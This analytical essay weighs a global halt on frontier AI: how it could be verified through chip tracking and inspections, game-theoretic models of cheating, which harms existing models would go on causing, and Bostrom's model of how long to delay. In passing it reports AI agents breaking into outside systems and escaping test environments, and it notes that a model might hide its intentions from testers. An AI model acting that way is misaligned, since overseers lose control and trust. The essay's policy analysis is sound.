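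Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, assuming that the other side will race can be enough to cause a race. But Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would race either way. If Beijing means what it said about fearmongering, or Trump cares more about the lead than about the risk, better monitoring alone won't produce an agreement.

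### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement with the same main limits as the model treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares, but they explain in much more detail how states that distrust each other could verify compliance. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions.

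The upper limit on training is again 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so the agreement would forbid training new models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Running at full capacity, 16 H100s would reach the lower training limit in about a week.

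Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They don't trust voluntary registration either, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Inspectors then have to check what the chips are doing, especially whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the data centres. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

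The agreement also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods from an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a training run, that would be evidence of banned research.

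None of this stops a country that breaks the rules openly. The coalition would respond with export controls and sanctions and then, if necessary, act to disrupt the project. Carlsmith says more explicitly that such action could include cyberattacks or military strikes. He suggests building approved data centres where they are easy to attack, so that each side knows it could stop the other. But he recognises that such strikes could start a war between great powers.

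The draft leaves the chips in existence for political reasons. This is an acknowledged weakness, because a country that walked out could start training quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries much longer to respond. A halt is also harder to enforce if someone has already trained a dangerous model, because the coalition then has to control the running of models as well as their training, and it can't recall a model whose weights are public.

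### Why algorithms are harder to watch than chips

Frontier AI depends on thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Carlsmith points to ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Inspectors can also look for large data centres by the electricity they use. In one respect chips are harder to control than uranium, because chips that could train a dangerous model also have many harmless uses, while uranium is useful mainly for power stations and bombs.

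Research on algorithms is much easier to hide, because it doesn't require a large building or a rare machine. Researchers do need chips for experiments, which limits what a secret group can do. But the United States could be fairly sure that China wasn't building new data centres and still not know whether Chinese researchers were improving their methods on hidden chips.

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so they gradually weaken any limit on compute. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders stop, a secret project with a fraction *f* of their compute catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months. A project with 10% of their compute needs about 27 months, and one with 1% needs about 53. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months per halving, so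 the project with 10% could take anywhere from about 17 to 47 months.

Scher and colleagues use a similar rate, with the compute required falling threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after a year and to one after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would be too many. If this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and don't think anyone should. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. This is why they want to restrict research, even though they consider such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

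Carlsmith expects AI research to slow during a halt because fewer people would work on it and there would be less compute for experiments, but he notes that AI systems that do research themselves could speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition that monitored compute could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was about to build world-ending AI. He is much less hopeful about a halt of several decades.

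### An agreement with a clock

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Their compute doubles every six months, and because four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research, their research capacity doubles every year. A country that starts cheating late in the pause therefore makes faster progress than one that cheats at the beginning. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only about 5.7 months if it cheated after two years, even though both countries had obeyed the agreement until then and the gap between their AI systems had not changed.

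If one country cheats on a halt, the other has less and less time to discover it and respond, so it needs better monitoring. To work out when monitoring becomes too expensive, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors discover cheating an average of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A country that compares the 2.5 from complying with the gamble of cheating will comply if *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, which corresponds to about a 32% chance of discovery in time.

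Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and each gains only 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race. So neither will pay for inspectors who would discover cheating in less than 18 months on average.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time if it cheats | Average time to discovery needed to deter it | Is it worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
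| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can never begin. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

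The model's dates deserve little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, yet in its main example, a leader that waits out a planned three-year pause while the follower cheats still reaches expert-beating AI first. In the model, the cheating country can also secretly restart its whole research programme, which would be very difficult with inspectors in every large data centre. A country that had only hidden chips would need longer. But any treaty that lets the stock of chips grow, as the draft agreement does, may be safe when the parties sign it and unsafe two years later. In the AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

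### What enforcement would cost

Carlsmith supports serious work towards a halt, but his main worry is that it could concentrate power. He thinks this risk is manageable within a single country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve new models without controlling them. It could also inspect a company's secret methods without passing them to competitors.

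An international body would find this much harder. To decide whether the world could safely resume development, it would have to examine the most advanced systems, and some of its staff would come from rival states. The United States would expect any method it disclosed to reach China, and perhaps a secret project through China. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing everything or by merging their work into one international project, but a single project would give very few people control of the most powerful technology. One country could instead gain military superiority and impose the halt on everyone else, which Carlsmith finds even more worrying.

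The surveillance is another danger. Carlsmith thinks that any system that could rule out secret research on algorithms, even within one country, would be "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues answer that racing ahead is more likely to lead to tyranny. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it. That is a good reason not to treat the present course as safe for democracy, but such a superintelligence may never be built, whereas the surveillance would begin with the agreement. Halting also prevents this concentration of power only while the halt lasts, unless people use the time to put better checks in place.

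Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a government might ban civilian work but exempt national security. Research would then move into military programmes, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. An international agreement that covered military projects could avoid this, but those are the projects governments would least want foreigners to inspect. Carlsmith adds that democracies might restrain themselves while authoritarian states caught up, and he thinks many people in AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this concern.

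Bostrom's list also includes political risks. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Badly written rules could keep companies busy with paperwork while the real danger grew. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that doesn't come, they may lose credibility, and some of their supporters might turn to violence. AI companies might respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and sidelining their own safety researchers. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he notes that even a failed campaign could do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

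In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), Katja Grace argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than making sure nobody stops AI too much. She thinks the harm from over-regulation is tiny compared with the harm from doing too little, and expects badly designed rules mostly to cause unintended slowing. She also thinks that involving the public isn't very dangerous, although some people treat the public like "a wild and crazy god".

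Grace's comparison of the stakes supports a global halt better than a national one. It is convincing if the rules apply to everyone, because too much caution might then mean losing some years of benefits, while too little could mean losing everything. It is less convincing if a rival keeps racing. The rule that raised the risk to 97% in Gan's model did so by slowing the leader, so the harm from unintended slowing isn't always small.

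### A pause that never ends

Temporary bans have ended in very different ways. Biologists who suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 soon resumed them under safety rules. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that led to a complete phase-out.

An AI pause could follow the German example if governments insisted on proof of safety before lifting it. Researchers might be unable to provide that proof for decades, because an advanced system might hide its intentions from the people testing it. Governments might also fear a sudden jump when the pause ended, and fear it more the longer they waited.

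Bostrom suggests that the people in charge may keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, like someone who has decided to go for a swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. He adds that decision-makers are rarely very old or very ill, so each new generation could have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent repeated delays if many countries could build AI, but he worries more about delays under a single dominant power or a well-coordinated international body.

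Grace finds this fear hard to understand. She compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it, and she sees no reason to think today's society will make better decisions than a future one.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects restarting to be difficult for a different reason. Recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. After that, progress would depend mainly on chips slowly getting better.

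This describes a slow recovery more than a permanent end, since better chips would eventually make AI cheap to build again. But Grace's own research at AI Impacts on nuclear power and solar geoengineering gives some reason to doubt her confidence. Unlike geoengineering, AI already has paying customers and large companies that would lobby to restart it. A permanent halt therefore seems unlikely, though a halt could plausibly last much longer than anyone planned.

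### Loose and tight halts

Evasion and permanence can't both be the main problem with the same halt, though opponents sometimes raise both objections. If evasion is widespread, someone builds advanced AI and the halt is over, so a halt that lasts for generations must have had very little evasion.

Bostrom describes a real choice between loose and tight enforcement of a halt. If enforcement is loose, development continues in the least cooperative countries or in secret programmes. Tight global enforcement stops development everywhere, so the ban may become permanent, and the system that enforces it might turn into a worldwide dictatorship.

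In Carlsmith's rough estimate, each tenfold cut in the compute available to secret projects adds about 27 months before they reach the level at which everyone else stopped. To reduce the hidden share of compute from 10% to 1%, inspectors would need good records of where chips went. To reduce it to 0.1%, they would have to find much smaller clusters, some of them in ordinary buildings. Slowing research on algorithms has a larger effect over long periods, but governments would have to monitor people as well as machines. If they halved the pace of that research, a project with 10% of the compute would need 53 months instead of 27, the same delay as cutting its compute to 1%.

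Governments might be able to enforce a halt of two to four years with a good inventory of chips and inspectors in the data centres, provided both superpowers take part. To enforce the decades-long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, governments would have to police research in every country throughout.

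## Which harms would AI that already exists go on causing?

Even a perfectly enforced halt would leave today's AI in use, and it would remain a state hazard. The harm it did each year could increase even if nobody improved the models.

### How harm can grow without new models

The harm a model causes depends on its abilities, how many people use it, and what they use it for. Organisations often take years to work out how to use a new technology, so use would probably keep spreading long after a halt. Running costs would probably fall too, since chips would keep improving under any halt that didn't cover them. A fraud that loses money at ten cents per written message may pay well at one cent.

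People also build tools that let a finished model do more. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it also released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for security flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Developers could keep adding such tools for years after the last training run, and some would help criminals.

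A company can withdraw or correct a model that it runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. One such model, GLM-5.3, shows how quickly advanced abilities spread. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave only trusted defenders access to it. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

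Other measurements put GLM-5.3 a little further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six or seven months behind the best closed models. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

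If only the leading companies stopped, open-weight developers would, at the recent pace, match the leaders' final abilities within about half a year and release those models for anyone to download. A training limit that bound all developers would prevent that, but it wouldn't remove GLM-5.3 from the computers that already hold a copy.

### Software security

Security researchers list publicly known software flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. In February 2026, forecasters at FIRST, an international body for security teams, expected about 59,000 new entries for the year. By June they had raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). The actual total passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck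 attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching.

FIRST's forecasters attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no broad decline in software quality, so the rise doesn't mean software became twice as dangerous. A flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, and if the developer fixes it before that happens, finding it has made people safer.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better measure of harm, and it has grown more slowly. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10%, to 495. Those 495 were 1.4% of the flaws recorded in the period, about half the peak share of 2.7% in late 2023. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days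 to 80.

Google's figures are more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that the company had counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, a yearly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025, when it counted 127. The two firms evidently count by different rules, because VulnCheck's total for six months is more than three times Google's total for eight. Both totals may be too low, since evidence of an attack often emerges months or years after a flaw is published. VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4% in November, but if that share holds steady while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too.

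AI therefore clearly accounts for much of the surge in discovered flaws, but its part in successful attacks is much less certain. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. This doesn't show how many attacks AI contributed to, because criminals can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found. Whatever the number is, criminals don't need stronger models to continue these attacks, because they already have access to GLM-5.3.

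AI agents have also broken into outside systems when nobody told them to. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and independent researchers revealed more cases of agents escaping from test environments. These cases show that existing models can cause this kind of harm. A halt might still make such incidents rarer, because companies would have fewer new models to test.

### Would stronger AI have helped the defenders?

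Bostrom's list of a pause's drawbacks includes longer exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce. Software defence is a good test of this claim because defenders have already used stronger AI to reduce such dangers.

At first the evidence supports him. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Garrity thinks the danger from AI-assisted discovery of flaws is overhyped, but he also thinks that, for now, giving defenders stronger models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. If a halt had begun in March 2026, defenders would never have had Mythos Preview.

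But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. By 2 November, Anthropic's programme had listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the list had grown by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

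The actual record is better than that. Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs by the end of November, about 12% of the 5,087, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic updates its ledger only occasionally, so some of that increase may come from earlier repairs that were recorded late. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Even so, the experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also think that repair, rather than discovery, is holding defenders back.

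Stronger AI might also help repair software by writing and testing fixes, and by making fewer mistakes that waste maintainers' time. For example, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from one of Anthropic's scanning services. Better reports would give them more time for real problems, although they would still have to check any fix before releasing it.

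The larger problem for Bostrom's claim is that a stronger model also creates some of the danger it is supposed to reduce. It can find flaws that earlier models missed, and defenders then have perhaps five to seven months to fix them before a similar open-weight model appears. If repairs take longer than that, each new generation of models puts more unfixed flaws within attackers' reach. Under a halt, the number of flaws that existing models can find would grow only as people wrote new code, so defenders would have a chance to work through them. But defenders would lose the advantage of having better models than the attackers. Bostrom is probably right that a halt would slow the discovery of flaws, but it's much less clear that it would leave software easier to attack.

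Bostrom writes in his paper that if death rates change dramatically around the time AI reaches human-level general ability, they are more likely to rise than fall. Specialised systems could help people make biological weapons or destabilise governments, while new medicines would take years to get through clinical trials. The protection he hopes for would therefore come mainly from superintelligence, and the next few generations of AI might increase the danger before then.

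### Employment

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers not hiring people rather than laying them off, which may be why it hasn't caused a sharp rise in unemployment.

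The report names AI only as a possible cause. Comparing employment with an old trend can show that jobs are missing, but not why. Companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic, for instance, or become more cautious when interest rates rose. The decline also began only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few businesses had done much with AI. RAISE US has a reason to pay attention to the problem, since it has more than $500 million to spend on educating and training workers whom AI displaces. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

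Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, reached a different result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to sort 321 occupations by how much AI they use, then compared how wages and employment changed in the heavy-use and light-use occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavy-use group, but they detected no effect on the number of jobs. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

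The two studies may disagree partly because Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025. But they also differ on who was harmed. The missing jobs are white-collar, while the wage losses in Edlich and Slok's data fall mainly on service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners. So AI has plausibly harmed some workers already, but nobody has firmly established how many or which ones.

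There is better evidence that the effect could grow without any new models. A 2025 MIT-led study compared 32,000 skills across 923 occupations with what AI tools could do at the time. It estimated that the tools overlapped with skills worth 11.7% of all American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year, according to Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026). Employers won't necessarily replace the workers who have these skills, but they had plenty of room to use more AI even before the much stronger models of 2026.

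In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey expect about 11 million American workers to need new occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending mainly on how quickly employers adopt automation. They think the economy could create more jobs than it loses, but only about one in seven of these workers could change occupations with little or no retraining. A halt would not stop employers from adopting the tools they can already buy. It would spare people whose work only a stronger model could do, and perhaps give the others more time to retrain.

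### Harm to users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and since the lawsuit it has added parental controls and other protections for teenagers.

Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, has faced similar lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. In November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

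The connection to AI is more direct in these cases than in employment, because the complaints concern what a chatbot wrote to a particular person. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused a death. A record of the conversation can show that it gave terrible advice, but not what the person would have done without it, and some of the many people who use chatbots would have been in crisis anyway. The complaints are also only allegations, and even if they are all true, a handful of cases can't show how often such harm occurs.

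A lonely teenager can become attached to a chatbot that is much less capable than frontier models. Stronger models might recognise a user's distress more reliably, or they might be more persuasive and harder to stop using. Companies can already make existing chatbots safer by adjusting their behaviour, checking users' ages and alerting people who can help. A halt on frontier AI wouldn't require them to do any of this, so protecting today's users is mostly a matter for courts and legislators.

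### Time to catch up

Supporters of a halt can accept all this and reply that people would get better at dealing with AI if it stopped changing so quickly. A court may take years to decide whether a chatbot was defective, and by then the company has usually replaced it several times. During a halt, people could adapt their laws, defences and habits to systems that stayed the same.

Some people are already adapting. Anthropic has given software developers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, but *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The 30-day deadline takes effect in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime. RAISE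 US is starting its programmes in four states. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, wants New Zealand to set up a national AI institute. He told Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, that it would make the country much better prepared for both existing and new harms.

None of this needed a halt to begin, which weakens the reply a little. But most of it is slow compared with AI development. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months, the world has roughly that long to prepare for a new ability before anyone can download it. That is enough time for a company to change its disclosure policy, but hardly enough for a country to set up an institute, let alone retrain millions of workers.

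The harm existing AI causes after a halt depends heavily on how fast people adapt. Suppose, for illustration, that its use grows by 50% a year for three years and then levels off, while better laws and defences reduce the harm from each use by 20% a year. Total harm rises by about 73% over the first three years (1.5³ × 0.8³ = 1.73) and then declines, falling below its original level in the sixth year. If the harm from each use falls by only 5% a year, total harm nearly triples and returns to its original level about 24 years after the halt. With adaptation that slow, a halt would look like a failure for a generation, though it might still prevent worse harm from stronger models.

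It is unclear how urgent the problem is. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is mildly encouraging, but attackers rarely announce which tools they use, and a month is a short time when the median flaw takes 80 days to go from publication to known exploitation.

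Bostrom objects to the idea of using a pause to adapt because an overhang could cause a sudden jump, leaving people no chance to learn from the weaker systems that would otherwise have come in between. A gradual restart would avoid much of this problem. People would also begin the next stage with several more years' experience of today's AI, though that experience might be a poor guide to much stronger systems.

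In the table below, "stop" means the harm would not occur while a halt held. "Cap" means the harm could grow, but probably less than with continued development. "Leave untouched" means the halt would make little direct difference.

| Harm | How firmly the evidence ties it to AI | What a halt would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that only stronger models could carry out | A forecast, based on rapid recent progress | Stop |
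| Attacks that use existing models | Likely, but the number is unknown | Cap, because use would spread while abilities stayed the same |
| Misuse of open-weight models already released | Strong in tests, with few public cases | Leave untouched, because nobody can recall them |
| Backlog of flaws that AI has found and nobody has fixed | Strong | Cap, because existing models would eventually run out of old flaws to find |
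| Lost jobs and lower pay from existing tools | Plausible but disputed | Leave untouched |
| Lost jobs that would require stronger models | A forecast | Stop |
| Harm to chatbot users | Direct in individual complaints, but unproven in court and of unknown frequency | Leave untouched, unless new laws change the products |

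## How many lives would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Deaths from disease and old age count against a halt only if more advanced AI would have prevented them. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent nearly all of them, and his 2026 paper is the fullest statement of the view that not building AI is deadly too. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

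Some opponents of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because it makes not developing AI look safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day but can expect to live only several more months. The operation might kill them at once or give them many more years in better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

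Bostrom takes a *person-affecting view*, judging a choice by its effects on people who already exist. He leaves aside the *impersonal view*, which counts all the lives a choice affects, including those of people who may never be born.

### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

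Suppose the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general condition that allows for the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). The value of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, the limit is 97.1%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

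The highest risk worth taking is far lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, for example because it cures many diseases but can't stop ageing. The average person would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if life also became twice as good, and 93% if life became ten times as good.

In this model, *x* is the chance of extinction. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be above 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%". But people might survive in terrible conditions. One reader replying to Bostrom on the forum LessWrong worried that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A life worse than death would have a negative *q*₁, and 1,400 years of it would be a strong reason not to launch.

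### How long to wait

People can also launch superintelligence later, once safety research has made it less dangerous. Bostrom assumes that the chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the old rate. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

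If the result is negative, it's best to launch at once. The table below gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
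| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper mistakenly gives 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model reported the error to Bostrom, and the formula confirms the corrected figure.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5% of the population dies, so waiting isn't worth it. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the risk falls to 2% after one year and to about 1% a few months later. After that, waiting longer can save very few lives because so little risk is left. Waits are longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

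The formula also has the disturbing consequence that the more slowly people make AI safer, the more danger they should accept. The risk at which they should stop waiting depends on how fast safety improves, but not on how dangerous AI was to begin with. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should launch at 18.6%, and if it falls by only 1% a year, at 69%.

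### Discounting, caution and the worse off

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If the value of a year falls by 3% for each year of delay, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 of today's years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then drops from 97% to 44%. Of all Bostrom's adjustments, discounting probably lowers the 97% figure the most, because most of the benefit lies centuries away.

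Discounting also lengthens the best wait. With a starting risk of 80% and safety progress of 1% a year, the wait grows from 14 years to 76, by which time most people alive today would be dead. But if life after the launch is much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement soon.

Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He makes each additional year worth a little less than the one before, using a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26 from research in health economics. This is still quite bold, because someone with that parameter would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the value of the years ahead.

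The next table shows how the adjustments change the wait when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the row above.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
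| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Risk remaining at launch, on the last set of assumptions | 17.9% | 20.6% | 21.4% |

These are averages, and the best date differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off favours launching sooner, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner.

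How long to wait depends on who counts as worse off. If it is those with the fewest years left, the old and ill get priority. But some people think a life of about 70 years is complete, so that dying at 30 is a tragedy and dying at 90 is not. Priority would then go to the young, who have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

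### Too many deaths in the model

Bostrom's timing model overstates the number of lives lost to a short delay about threefold. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which would be about 200 million people in a world of eight billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or slightly under 0.8%. The two figures differ because he gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, set so that the average person lives another 40 years. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now, so the model moves many of their deaths forward.

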